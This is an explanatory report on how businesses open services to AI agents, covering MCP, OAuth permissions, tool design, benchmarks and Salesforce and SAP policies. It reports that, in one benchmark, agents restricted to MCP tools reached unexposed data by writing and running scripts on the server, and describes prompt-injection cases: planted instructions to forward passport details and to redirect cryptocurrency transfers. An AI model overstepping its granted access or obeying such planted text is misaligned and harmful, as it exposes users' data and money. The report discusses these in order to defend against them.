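# Opening services to AI agents: business strategy, access control and agents as customers

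## What it means to open a service to AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and carries out a sequence of actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. A chatbot asked about flights from Montreal to Boston suggests some, while an agent can complete the booking and have the details sent to the traveller's inbox, as Lù, Kamath and colleagues explain in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025). A company opens its service to agents when it builds or approves a way for programs to read data, change records or buy things without working through pages meant for people. Most of the disputes concern outside agents, which are made by a company other than the one whose service they use.

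### One flight change, three routes

Take a traveller with a return ticket between New York and Atlanta who wants to fly home on 24 June instead of 18 June.

A screen-driven agent would use the airline's website as the traveller does. At each step, the browser software sends the model a picture of the page, a text outline of its elements, or both. The model picks one action, such as a click or some typing, the browser performs it, and the process repeats with the new page. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the airline's cooperation. But web pages contain a lot that the model doesn't need. Lù and colleagues note that a page's full element tree can exceed a million tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for), so a 20-step task could cost about $40 at 2025 prices. That is close to a worst case. The consultancy Bain tested whether AI tools could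 book, though not change, flights with several European and North American airlines. It counted an attempt as a success if the tool reached the payment page, but no tool did so reliably. Browser agents got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors, sometimes for 10 to 20 minutes, before giving up and turning to a travel agency or price-comparison site.

An API is a set of operations a service offers to other programs. Duffel, a company that gives travel sellers software access to airlines, has one for searching, booking and changing flights. An endpoint is the address at which a program calls one of these operations. Duffel has one endpoint for looking up a change request and another for confirming a change. Duffel's *Changing an Order* describes the procedure in four steps. First, the program sends a request that names the flight to remove and the route and date to add. Second, it reviews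 the offers that come back, each with a price difference and the airline's penalty (£50 and £25 in the worked example). Third, it creates a pending change from one of the offers. Fourth, it confirms the change. According to Duffel's *Order Changes*, the airline's booking doesn't change and the charge doesn't go through until this last call. The program has no date picker to get stuck on, but someone at the travel company has to read the documentation and write code for the four steps beforehand.

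An interface made for agents offers the same kind of operations in the form of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs, so that a model can work out which one to call. Many such interfaces use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling a service's operations. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that the important difference is who assembles the workflow. A website's designers fix it in advance, while an agent selects and combines operations as it goes. Sabre (2025), a travel technology company, announced such an interface for its booking systems. PhocusWire reported that one use Sabre proposed was an agent that waits on hold with an airline during a disruption and then handles the rebooking and payment.

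### Reliability, cost and visibility

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test on flight changes, but good comparisons exist elsewhere. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms (ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext). They kept the model fixed and changed only the agent's route into the platform. The "terminal" agent in the table typed commands and wrote its own API requests.

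| Route | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal, direct to the API | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Off-the-shelf MCP server | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| One general-purpose API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

With these models, the browser was about as reliable as the API but several times as expensive. Matching the API's reliability through the browser requires a strong model. With Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model whose weights are public, the browser agent succeeded on 25% of tasks and the terminal agent on 46%.

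The dismal line for MCP servers looks like a verdict on agent interfaces, and it isn't one. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, yet none of them could order from the service catalogue or read a dashboard chart, and gaps of this kind put 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks out of reach. Where a suitable tool existed, it often accepted only a few of the fields that the underlying API accepts. The ERPNext server, with just seven general tools, came closest to the other routes. And when Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single tool that could send any request to the API, nearly the whole gap closed, at the lowest cost of all. (They work for ServiceNow, but the servers they tested were open-source ones, used as they came.)

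Other tests also suggest that an agent interface is about as good as its coverage of a service's operations. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on four simulated shops whose MCP servers covered search, cart and checkout. On a scale where 1 means that an agent found all the right products and no wrong ones, agents averaged 0.75 through MCP and 0.67 through web pages. The average task took 62 seconds and cost $0.27 through MCP, compared with 291 seconds and $0.52 through web pages. However, in *MCPWorld* (2025), a test of agents that operate computer applications, agents succeeded 71% of the time using only the screen and 53% using only MCP. Missing operations caused almost half of the MCP failures.

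A business chooses how much of its service to open to agents, and many open only part of it. According to *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026), public APIs often handle search and lookup, while the steps that complete a task are available only on the website. Keys, app registration and quotas can also restrict access. Agents may not use an interface even when it is available. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested agents on one software task, and only six of twenty-one runs relied exclusively on the MCP tools attached to them.

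The routes also differ in what the business can see. A request to an API normally carries a credential, so the airline can tie each operation to an account, although the credential alone won't show whether a model or a conventional script made the choice. A screen-driven agent can work inside the traveller's own logged-in session. It may identify itself to the site, for example through a cryptographic scheme from Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites. If it doesn't, the site has to judge by behaviour. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that a common kind of browser automation makes agents detectable even when they replay real human cursor movements, because the software still triggers its actions through program calls. Since this sign comes from the automation software, an agent that controlled the browser differently might not show it. *Proof-of-Agentness*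 (2026) casts more doubt on judging by behaviour, since agent traffic overlaps with that of people and ordinary bots, and a script can pose as an agent.

### Credentials, and why agents strain them

Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when the airline checks a password before showing the traveller a booking. Authorisation determines what that party may do. The traveller may move this flight but not a stranger's. An agent with the password could do anything the traveller can, so services issue access tokens, credentials that let a program act on an account without the password. The sample request in Duffel's *Order Change Requests* includes a token alongside the address. A token's scopes limit what an agent may do with it. With a read-only scope, an agent could look up the 18 June flight but not move it.

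All of this predates agents. An ordinary client makes the calls that its developer wrote, whereas an agent chooses its calls at run time and may find some that nobody planned. On 12 of the ServiceNow tasks, an agent restricted to MCP tools reached data that no tool exposed, by creating a script and running it on the server. A short tool list therefore restricts an agent less than it appears to. Bechard and colleagues argue for limiting the credential instead, by giving the agent an account with a narrow role or read-only access, so that the limits also apply to calls nobody planned. They did not test this arrangement against attackers.

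Agents also read free text, and a language model may treat any text as an instruction. Prompt injection is the placing of instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. For example, someone might hide a line in a hotel description instructing an AI travel agent to forward the guest's passport details. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. An airline's support agent with access to every booking would be a confused deputy if a caller tricked it into cancelling a stranger's flight.

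An agent has a person's access rights but works at a program's speed, so it may reach limits that human customers never did. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy*, an essay by an engineer who helped build the API of the hosting company Heroku, suggests giving agents only slightly more room than people. An agent could occasionally check LinkedIn for its user's old colleagues, but would be banned for copying the entire social graph. Slack's limit of about 50 channel reads a minute is ample for one person's account but far too low for an app with many users. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a powerful key to a site's internal API can bypass checks designed for people, such as password prompts and two-factor authentication.

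### The case for opening

Y Combinator, the American start-up investor, put "Software for Agents" on its Summer 2026 list of companies it wants founders to build. Presenting the idea, Aaron Epstein predicted that the internet's next trillion users would be agents and said that almost no software exists for them. According to UrbanGeekz's *Y Combinator Reveals 15 Startup Ideas It Wants Founders to Build* (2026), agents already do research and manage workflows, but they are slow and brittle because they have to use interfaces designed for clicking. Epstein wanted APIs, MCP servers, command-line tools and documentation thorough enough for an agent to discover a product, sign up and start work without human involvement. He thought every major category of software needed to be rebuilt this way. VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups* (2026) lists identity, permissions and payments as further opportunities.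 The trillion figure is a slogan, and Y Combinator, which invests $500,000 in each company it accepts, profits if founders believe in the market.

Some harder evidence suggests that closed services lose business. In a separate test of flight searches, Bain found that language models went directly to airlines' websites only about 5% of the time. They frequently sent users to online travel agencies even when a particular airline was the first choice, which Bain attributes to the agencies' cleaner and more structured data. The airline still carries the passenger in these cases, but the agency has the direct relationship with the customer.

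It is less certain whether agents will generally favour services that open to them. IDC's *The Agent Takeover* (2026) argues that agents will select business software by how dependably it exposes its functions, and Grimnes (2026), in *Is MCP a sign of the reopening of the internet?*, already regards the lack of an agent interface as a good reason not to choose a product. Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, has said that all software must become available without a screen, according to Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* (2026). These views come mostly from analysts and vendors with a stake in the answer. Still, the idea has attracted investment. Y Combinator (2026) lists a start-up, Armature, that measures whether coding agents pick a client's product and adjusts the documentation until they do.

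The saving on integration is more plausible. With an ordinary API, every partner writes and maintains its own connecting code. An agent can often work out the operations for itself, and in the tests by Bechard and colleagues, access to official documentation made almost no difference to overall success. The models may already have known two of the platforms, so an obscure service shouldn't count on the same result. Whoever pays for the model benefits from the lower cost per task. The business gains only indirectly, by being a cheap place for agents to get things done.

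### The case against

An agent that fetches a price through an API doesn't see banners or sponsored listings, which matters to retailers that earn a lot from advertising. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* predicts that platforms that depend on advertising, such as Instagram and TikTok, will do little to open up, as will monopolies that feel no pressure to change. A company also loses direct contact with the customer, and with it the chance to suggest extras or learn what the customer hesitated over. IDC warns software vendors that they could end up as infrastructure beneath somebody else's agent.

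Agents also add load, and repeatedly serving them full pages can slow a site for everyone else. Bots' share of web traffic grew rapidly in 2025, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026). Fraud becomes harder to sort out when an agent has a customer's passwords and card details, because an unauthorised purchase then comes from the customer's own account. Any access wide enough for useful comparison can also be used for copying, including by an agent working for a competitor.

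Refusing agents does not solve all of these problems, because screen-driven agents arrive uninvited. Keeping them out takes detection or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots). Lù and colleagues point out that harder puzzles shut out legitimate human users, and that blanket bans harm people who rely on agents as assistive technology. They argue that a dedicated interface would reduce load by sending less data and queuing agent requests. Load is therefore at least as good a reason to open a service as to refuse. Better engineering cannot solve the advertising problem, however, because an efficient agent interface leaves out the material that advertisers pay for.

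### Social networks and banks

Companies have opened their services to other people's programs before. Around 2010, Facebook released an API with extensive access to its data, and Twitter's API was so open that a program needed only a username and password. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* attributes this openness to both goodwill and self-interest, since outside developers would build extensions that brought growth. Twitter, in search of revenue, then restricted and eventually locked out rival apps for reading tweets. Facebook tightened access after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which one app had collected data on millions of users. Instagram withdrew its public API rather than share advertising revenue. According to Grimnes, Facebook also let newcomers import their friends from MySpace, then made it hard to export the same information from Facebook.

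The essay argues that agents change a platform's incentives to open up. The old APIs helped outsiders build products on top of a platform, sometimes in competition with it, while an agent mostly does for one user what that user could already do in the platform's own app. The platform can therefore set tight rate limits and give agents the same permissions as the app. This argument is reasonable for services that users pay for, but it doesn't apply to those funded by advertising.

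Programs were accessing bank accounts before banks offered them a way to do so. Budgeting apps used screen scraping, which meant taking a customer's online-banking password, logging in as the customer and copying the balances off the page. According to Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, each app had to build its own bank connections until Plaid offered a shared layer that reduced the job to one tap. Direct access for customers has come more slowly. The Heroku engineer still has to log in to two banks and pass several security checks to move $100 between them, and neither bank has a good API. Because people seldom change banks, the banks have lost little by not having one.

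## The Model Context Protocol: how an agent finds and calls a service

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a job for agents similar to the one Plaid does for bank connections, but it is a published standard that any company can implement, whereas Plaid's connections belong to one company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, when each pairing of an agent and a service usually needed its own connecting code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a multiplication problem. With 5 agent products and 200 services, connecting every product to every service takes 5 × 200 = 1,000 custom links. If each product and each service implements one shared standard instead, the total is 5 + 200 = 205 implementations. Adding a sixth agent product would then take one more implementation instead of 200 more links.

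OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). That December, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. *From TCP/IP to MCP* cites a February 2026 count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer a service's operations to agents. In July 2026 the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number above 400 million, a fourfold rise that year. These totals are a poor measure of how often agents call services, because automated build systems can download the same kit repeatedly. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other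 software, provided a better indication of use. It said in the release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

### A refund, message by message

Suppose an online shop lets customers' agents claim refunds, and a customer tells her assistant that a mug from order A1047 arrived broken. The shop runs an MCP server. The assistant uses a model to choose its actions and an MCP client to exchange messages with servers.

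The shop first describes its refund tool. The shop is invented, but the format below comes from *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026.

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund a damaged or missing item to the original card. Cannot be undone. Call find_order first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
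      "item": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "In pounds"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The input schema defines a valid call, and the server must check each call against it.

To find out what the shop offers, the client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with the descriptions of the tools available to that caller, and the client gives them to the model along with the customer's message. The model picks `refund_order` and fills in the inputs. The client then sends the call (shown here without the version and client details that every request must also carry):

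```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund_order",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "A1047", "item": "mug", "amount": 18.00}}}
```

The shop's server checks the order, makes the refund through its ordinary payment system and replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Refunded £18.00 for 1 mug, order A1047."}]}}
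```

The matching `id` ties the reply to the request. The client passes the text to the model, which writes a message to let the customer know that her money is on its way. The shop and the assistant's developer didn't need to know about each other beforehand.

### How the agent gets permission

Nothing so far shows that the customer placed order A1047. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a procedure for this, based on OAuth, a long-established standard for issuing access tokens.

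1. The client sends a request without a token. The shop's server refuses it with the error code 401 and gives the address of a document about itself. It can also name the scope the client needs, such as `orders:read`.
2. The client reads the document to learn which login server handles the shop's accounts. It then fetches the login server's own description, which lists the addresses for the remaining steps.
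3. The client identifies itself to the login server. If the two have no prior arrangement, the preferred method is for the client to use a web address as its ID. The login server fetches a document from that address, which lists the places to which it may send the customer back after login.
4. The client opens the login page in the customer's browser. She signs in and agrees that the assistant may see her orders and claim refunds.
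5. The login server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code. The client exchanges this code, plus a secret it generated earlier, for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the secret.
6. The client attaches the token to every request it makes to the shop.

In steps 4 and 5, the client must also specify that the token is for this shop's MCP server. The server must reject tokens meant for any other service and must not forward the customer's token elsewhere. Otherwise, if the shop and a calendar app used the same login provider, a token the customer granted for her calendar might also give access to her shop account.

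The customer doesn't have to grant every permission at once. If she has agreed only to order lookups, the server returns error code 403 for a refund call, along with the name of the missing scope. The client can then ask the login server for the old and new scopes together. This lets a shop wait to ask for permission to move money until a customer needs a refund.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server with no login still conforms to the standard. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites a scan by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication.

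### What changed in July 2026

Under the previous version of the specification, from November 2025, a client first had to send an introductory message, and the server replied with a session number. The client included this number in all later requests. A preview of the new release, which prints the same call in both versions, explains that this tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the number (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That is awkward for a shop that runs twenty copies to handle demand. The new version removes both the introduction and the session (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer.

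A shop may still need to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a basket. The server then returns an identifier for the basket, and the model includes it in the next call. The specification advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier, because knowing it shouldn't be enough to get access to the basket.

Requests sent over the web must now also name the operation and the tool in their headers, which are separate from the main message. Equipment in front of the server can therefore limit or count refund calls without reading their contents. This is also a convenient point for a company that charges by the operation to measure usage.

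Two of the security changes affect the login procedure. When a login server's response includes its identity, the client must now confirm that this is the server it expected before sending the temporary code anywhere. This prevents the client from giving a malicious login server a code issued by an honest one. The new version also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, an older way for unknown clients to register on the spot. Bucknall and colleagues report that it required expertise many server developers lacked, and they cite a study of real servers with authorisation in which 96.6% had a flaw in this method, including flaws that let attackers intercept login codes. The old method will remain for at least twelve months so that existing software keeps working.

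One simplification means that clients can no longer resume a reply after the connection breaks. The reply is lost, and the client has to send the call again with a new ID. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if the shop had already paid the £18 refund when the connection broke, repeating the call could pay it twice.

### Designing tools for agents

MCP defines how an agent's call is sent to a service. The business decides what its tools do and what they return, so a tool can follow the protocol and still be badly designed. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) argue that conventional business APIs suit agents poorly because they assume the caller already knows exact identifiers. When a person picks "downtown branch" from a menu, the website supplies the branch's 32-character code. An agent that starts with only the name may make up the code.

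Pan and Hou's design therefore lets the agent describe what it wants in words. The tool searches for matches and, if two branches fit, returns both and prompts the agent to choose. Other tools preview an action, carry it out, check the result or suggest how to recover from an error. Each response also contains a confidence score, the evidence behind it and possible next steps. Few tools need all six stages. Of the 85 tools in the system, which handles work orders for chains of stores, 38 only search and 5 support all six.

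The model has to read the tool descriptions before it can choose a tool, so a long list uses up tokens on every task. The tests by Bechard and colleagues showed that a single general tool can be enough. But if the shop put everything behind one tool, a header naming the tool would no longer distinguish a refund from a lookup. A few tools named after tasks, such as `find_order`, `preview_refund` and `refund_order`, seem a sensible compromise for a service that moves money.

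Error messages should help the agent work out what to do next. MCP separates malformed requests, which a model can rarely fix, from failures inside a tool, which it often can. The specification recommends that clients pass messages about tool failures to the model. If an agent has typed £81 instead of £18, "Error 400" is of little use, but "This mug cost £18.00; request that amount or less" lets it correct the call without bothering the customer.

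Before an action that is hard to reverse, the shop can show what is about to happen. Duffel already does this for flight changes by giving a priced offer before the final confirmation. MCP's July version lets a server do it in the middle of a call. The server returns a question, such as "Refund £18.00 to the card ending 4410?", instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, which hosts databases, said it looked forward to using this to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. But the answer reaches the shop through the agent's own software, so the shop has to trust that the software asked the customer. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

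Repeated calls need a different protection. In Pan and Hou's system, every tool that changes something uses a key built from selected inputs. If a second call arrives with the same key within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result without repeating the change. This would solve the shop's problem with lost replies if the shop chose the inputs carefully. If the key contained only the order number and the amount, a customer with two broken £18 mugs would get only one refund.

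Some actions should wait for approval from a person at the business. Pan and Hou give each tool a base risk from 0 (low) to 3 (critical) and adjust it for each call. They add 1 each for an irreversible action, for affecting more than ten records, and for handling more than five items in a batch. They subtract 1 each for affecting a single record and for staying within one's own store. A call with a total of 2 or more requires approval. With a base of 1, a refund on one order would score 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and run without approval, while refunds on twelve orders at once would score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3 and wait. The system stores the exact inputs while a call waits, so the call runs with the inputs the approver saw. But the formula doesn't include the amount of money involved. A £2,000 refund on one order would also score 0, so a shop would have to add a rule for large amounts.

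Pan and Hou tested the design by giving one model, MiniMax-M2.7, the same 50 tasks with a conventional API and with theirs. The conventional API came with full documentation and worked examples for looking up identifiers and retrying after errors. Two people judged the results.

| Measure | Conventional API | Agent-first API |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from wrong or invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
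| Successful recoveries from errors | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks needing human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Average latency | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Average tokens used | 1,840 | 2,520 |

Success rose from 64% to 88%. The test changed everything at once, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. But the table shows 12 fewer failed tasks and 12 fewer identifier errors, which suggests that most of the gain came from letting the agent describe things in words. The case for previews and approvals rests more on the damage they might prevent than on these results. The effect on speed and token use is also unclear. The table shows higher latency and token use, yet a separate analysis in the same paper reports a net saving per task of 1.3 seconds and 680 tokens. The researchers tested only one model, on their own system, and a stronger model might guess fewer identifiers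 and gain less.

### What the protocol leaves open

Even a well-designed refund tool relies on controls that MCP doesn't require. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists six weaknesses in how the protocol handles authorisation. The first is that MCP has no authentication for individual tools, so an agent that has logged in to a server can by default use every tool there. Anyone who takes over a server with many tools also gets the powers of them all. The paper dates from April 2026, and the July specification offers partial remedies. A server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes allow, and it may demand an extra scope for refunds. But a shop that issues one broad scope for everything still complies with the specification.

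The missing link between a call and the consent behind it is harder to fix. Suppose the customer disputes the refund and says she only asked where her parcel was. The shop's records show a valid token and a well-formed call. The token shows that she once agreed to let the assistant claim refunds, but the call doesn't record what she asked for that day. The call would look the same if a hidden instruction in a product review had prompted the refund.

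Otsuka and colleagues also complain that records end up scattered across the logs of different tools. The July version helps by standardising the labels that let engineers trace a call from the assistant through the MCP server to the systems behind it, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*. A trace would help the shop reconstruct what happened, but it wouldn't prove that the customer had agreed to it.

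MCP also has no compulsory review of servers, as Li and colleagues point out, and people often install them straight from public code repositories. By contrast, OpenAI checked every plugin for ChatGPT, an earlier and now discontinued way of connecting services, before listing it in its store. The official MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they control a code repository or web domain, but Errico and colleagues note that it doesn't inspect the code. They found two packages with names that made them look like Slack's own MCP server at a time when Slack had none. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

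An agent connected to several servers may call the wrong one. Two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, and the specification leaves it to the client to tell them apart. The client can't rely on the name a server gives for itself, because nobody has verified it, as the developer documentation in Model Context Protocol's *mcp types* warns. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) traces this risk to the lack of any mandatory check that a tool belongs to the provider the agent intended.

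### AgentBound: permissions for servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where they can usually read any file that the user can. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating them more like phone apps. Each server comes with a policy that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. When the server starts, the user approves specific resources, such as one folder and one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks all other access, without requiring changes to the server's code.

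Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate the policies from source code for 296 of the most popular servers. They report 80.9% accuracy, but this figure is based on only 21 developer verdicts. They sent policies to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters never responded. Of those who reached a verdict, 17 accepted the policy and 4 rejected it.

In a second check, two of the researchers wrote policies by hand for 48 servers. The generated policies agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual permissions. That figure makes the generated policies look more accurate than they are, because most servers need only a few permissions and many of the decisions are easy. The complete policies matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the mistakes were omitted permissions. An omission would stop a legitimate server from doing part of its job until somebody corrected the policy,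 but it is safer than granting a permission the server doesn't need.

AgentBound blocked nine attacks that tried to reach files, commands or web addresses outside the policy. One came from a maps server that had been altered to contact an unfamiliar address instead of Google's. AgentBound delayed server startup by up to about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a thousandth of a second. It could not stop attacks that stayed within the permitted access. For instance, a time server's description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server, but the time server itself did nothing forbidden. Similarly, AgentBound could keep a refund server away from the customer's private files, but it couldn't determine which refunds she wanted. A customer also can't put a container around a server that runs on the shop's machines.

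### Whose job is it?

Defenders of MCP can reply that many of these gaps are flaws in particular products, not in the protocol. Refund decisions are outside the scope of a protocol for carrying calls, and the specification already requires servers to check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. In April 2026, the security company OX Security showed that official MCP kits pass the command for starting a local server to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the assistant's settings could run any program. Anthropic made a similar defence, replying that MCP is designed on the assumption that those settings are trustworthy and that whoever builds the assistant is responsible for protecting them. OX's proposed fix would also have broken the way every existing local server starts.

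Li and colleagues distinguish properties that a specification fixes for everyone from those that it leaves to each implementation. They say the second group includes where code runs, how it is isolated and how broad its permissions are. On this view, AgentBound is the right sort of remedy, since anyone can adopt it without changing MCP. Any shop can likewise set separate scopes for refunds.

The reply works less well for consent. A shop can't verify the customer's instruction unless the assistant sends evidence of it in a shared format. When nearly every server in a study gets the same procedure wrong, it isn't much comfort that a careful developer could have got it right. MCP's maintainers seem to have accepted this when they deprecated the old registration method.

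### The precedent of the early internet

Bucknall and colleagues think delay will make such repairs more expensive. A small community of researchers who largely trusted one another designed the internet's basic protocols, and security came later. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still defaulted to the unencrypted version. The technology worked, but certificates were costly and hard to install, and sites lost little by going without. Adoption became widespread after free certificates, browser warnings and a US government requirement for federal websites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for MCP: free automated scanning, default warnings about unverified servers, and verification requirements from large buyers.

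They concede that the comparison is imperfect and that they haven't shown that MCP already has a security deficit. MCP has also grown faster than the internet did, which leaves less time for repairs. It reached 70,000 potential servers in 15 months, while the internet took about two decades to connect a comparable number of computers. But the protocol can still change, since the July version broke existing software only eight months after the previous version.

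A small group can make such decisions quickly. MCP has two lead maintainers, who are appointed for life and have final authority, and six core maintainers below them. The foundation caps its top tier of members at eight, and AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all the places. Each company appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares one board seat, and the tiers below have none. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter.

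The Internet Engineering Task Force, which looks after most internet protocols, fills many of its senior posts through a committee of ten randomly selected participants, and members can petition to remove leaders. Critics say companies dominate it by paying staff to take part. Bucknall and colleagues found no abuse of power at MCP, and they acknowledge that central control might help security. But they worry that a lead maintainer could favour their employer's products or hold back a feature that helps a rival, and that the wider community would have no way to remove that person. A business that objected could in theory adopt a competing protocol, but many of the companies that might back one already support MCP through the foundation.

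## Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow: opening, restricting and charging for agent access

Companies usually pay for business software by the seat, a licence for one human user. An agent that does the work of ten employees might need only one login, so the vendor's income can fall even if its software is used as much as before. In 2026 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, opened its platform to outside agents and then moved towards charging for some of them. SAP, whose software runs large companies' accounts, purchasing and supply chains, prohibited outside agents from using its APIs except by approved routes. Both companies are moving towards metered access, charging for each operation an agent performs instead of for each human user.

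### Why Salesforce opened its platform

In March 2026, Salesforce co-founder Parker Harris asked why anyone should ever log into Salesforce again. A month later, the company announced Headless 360. "Headless" software works without its own screens, and Salesforce said everything on its platform was now available as an API, an MCP tool or a typed command.

Much of this was not new. Winkelmeyer (2026), in *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers*, counts more than 60 MCP tools and 30 sets of instructions for coding agents, alongside 220 commands and more than 4,000 existing APIs. The MCP tools can't cover everything the APIs do. Winkelmeyer, who leads Salesforce's work with outside developers, calls the interfaces for building software mature, but those for agents doing everyday work supported only simple uses at that point, such as fetching a case summary into Slack.

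An agent that connects this way acts as a particular user, with that user's permissions, and can call only the tools that the customer has exposed. The customer's validation rules and approval chains still apply. However, companies that relied on screens to prevent mistakes need other safeguards. If a form hides the discount field from junior sales staff but nothing else protects it, an agent calling the API bypasses that restriction. Winkelmeyer therefore tells developers to enforce such rules in the data model.

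Salesforce is paid per human user, but those seats were already in doubt. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes a company trying to shake off fears that AI would make its products obsolete, with workers doing most tasks through a chatbot. Keeping agents out would not save those seats if customers moved to a rival that let agents in. Salesforce argues that a model connected to a bare database lacks information such as whether a customer has an open complaint and a renewal due in 30 days, or which approvals a discount needs. If that is right, Salesforce can do without people using its screens as long as agents keep working inside its platform, though it would need a different way to charge for them.

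### Registration, then credits

In May 2025, Salesforce introduced Flex Credits, which customers spend when its own Agentforce agents perform actions (Salesforce, 2025). In October 2026, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, perhaps as early as November, and described this as a step towards charging for them. Registration comes first because a vendor can't bill agents differently from ordinary software until it can tell the two apart.

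The pricing followed on 3 December. According to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), Salesforce now distinguishes agents that belong to business teams from "enterprise" agents, which are more autonomous. Enterprise agents will consume Flex Credits when they use Salesforce's MCP server. It is unclear whether Salesforce made registration compulsory in November, and LeMagIT described the credit charge as still to come.

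The distinction resembles the way Salesforce charges for its own agents. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* offers licensed users unmetered use of agents that help employees, while other agent work can be bought with credits or by the conversation. The seat fee would cover an agent that assists a paying user, and usage charges would cover one that might replace that user. This makes commercial sense, but autonomy is hard to measure. If a salesperson starts an assistant at nine and doesn't look at it again until five, it isn't obvious which price should apply.

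### What SAP's policy forbids

SAP's API policy, published on 27 April 2026, limits customers to published APIs, used for the purposes in their documentation (SAP, 2026). Clause 2.2.2 prohibits using APIs to connect generative or partly autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through SAP-endorsed routes. The clause also prohibits scraping and large-scale copying of data.

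Suppose a manufacturer has a script that copies every new order from SAP to its warehouse system. The script makes the same calls each time, so it can continue if the documentation covers that use. An agent that looks at late orders and decides which suppliers to chase chooses its own calls, so it has to use an approved route even if it has the same API and login as the script.

SAP bars customers from getting around its rules with proxies, custom code or impersonation. It can monitor use and slow, suspend or end access. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a user group's account of an SAP webinar, describes the alternatives.

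| Route | What it is for | Conditions as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol by which agents exchange tasks | Handing a task to one of SAP's own agents, such as Joule | SAP's preferred route, though its dedicated gateway was not yet available |
| MCP Gateway | Turning existing APIs into tools that outside agents can call | Included in the two higher editions of SAP's Integration Suite |
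| Business Data Cloud | Moving data in bulk for analysis | A separate SAP product |
| Another company's MCP server | Connecting agents without SAP's gateway | The customer is responsible for security and maintenance |

The MCP Gateway gives each agent its own credentials with limited scopes and lets the customer see which agents use which tools. The gateway was very new at the time of the webinar. About 20 customers had tried it in beta, and none had gone live on the general release.

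### The June enforcement

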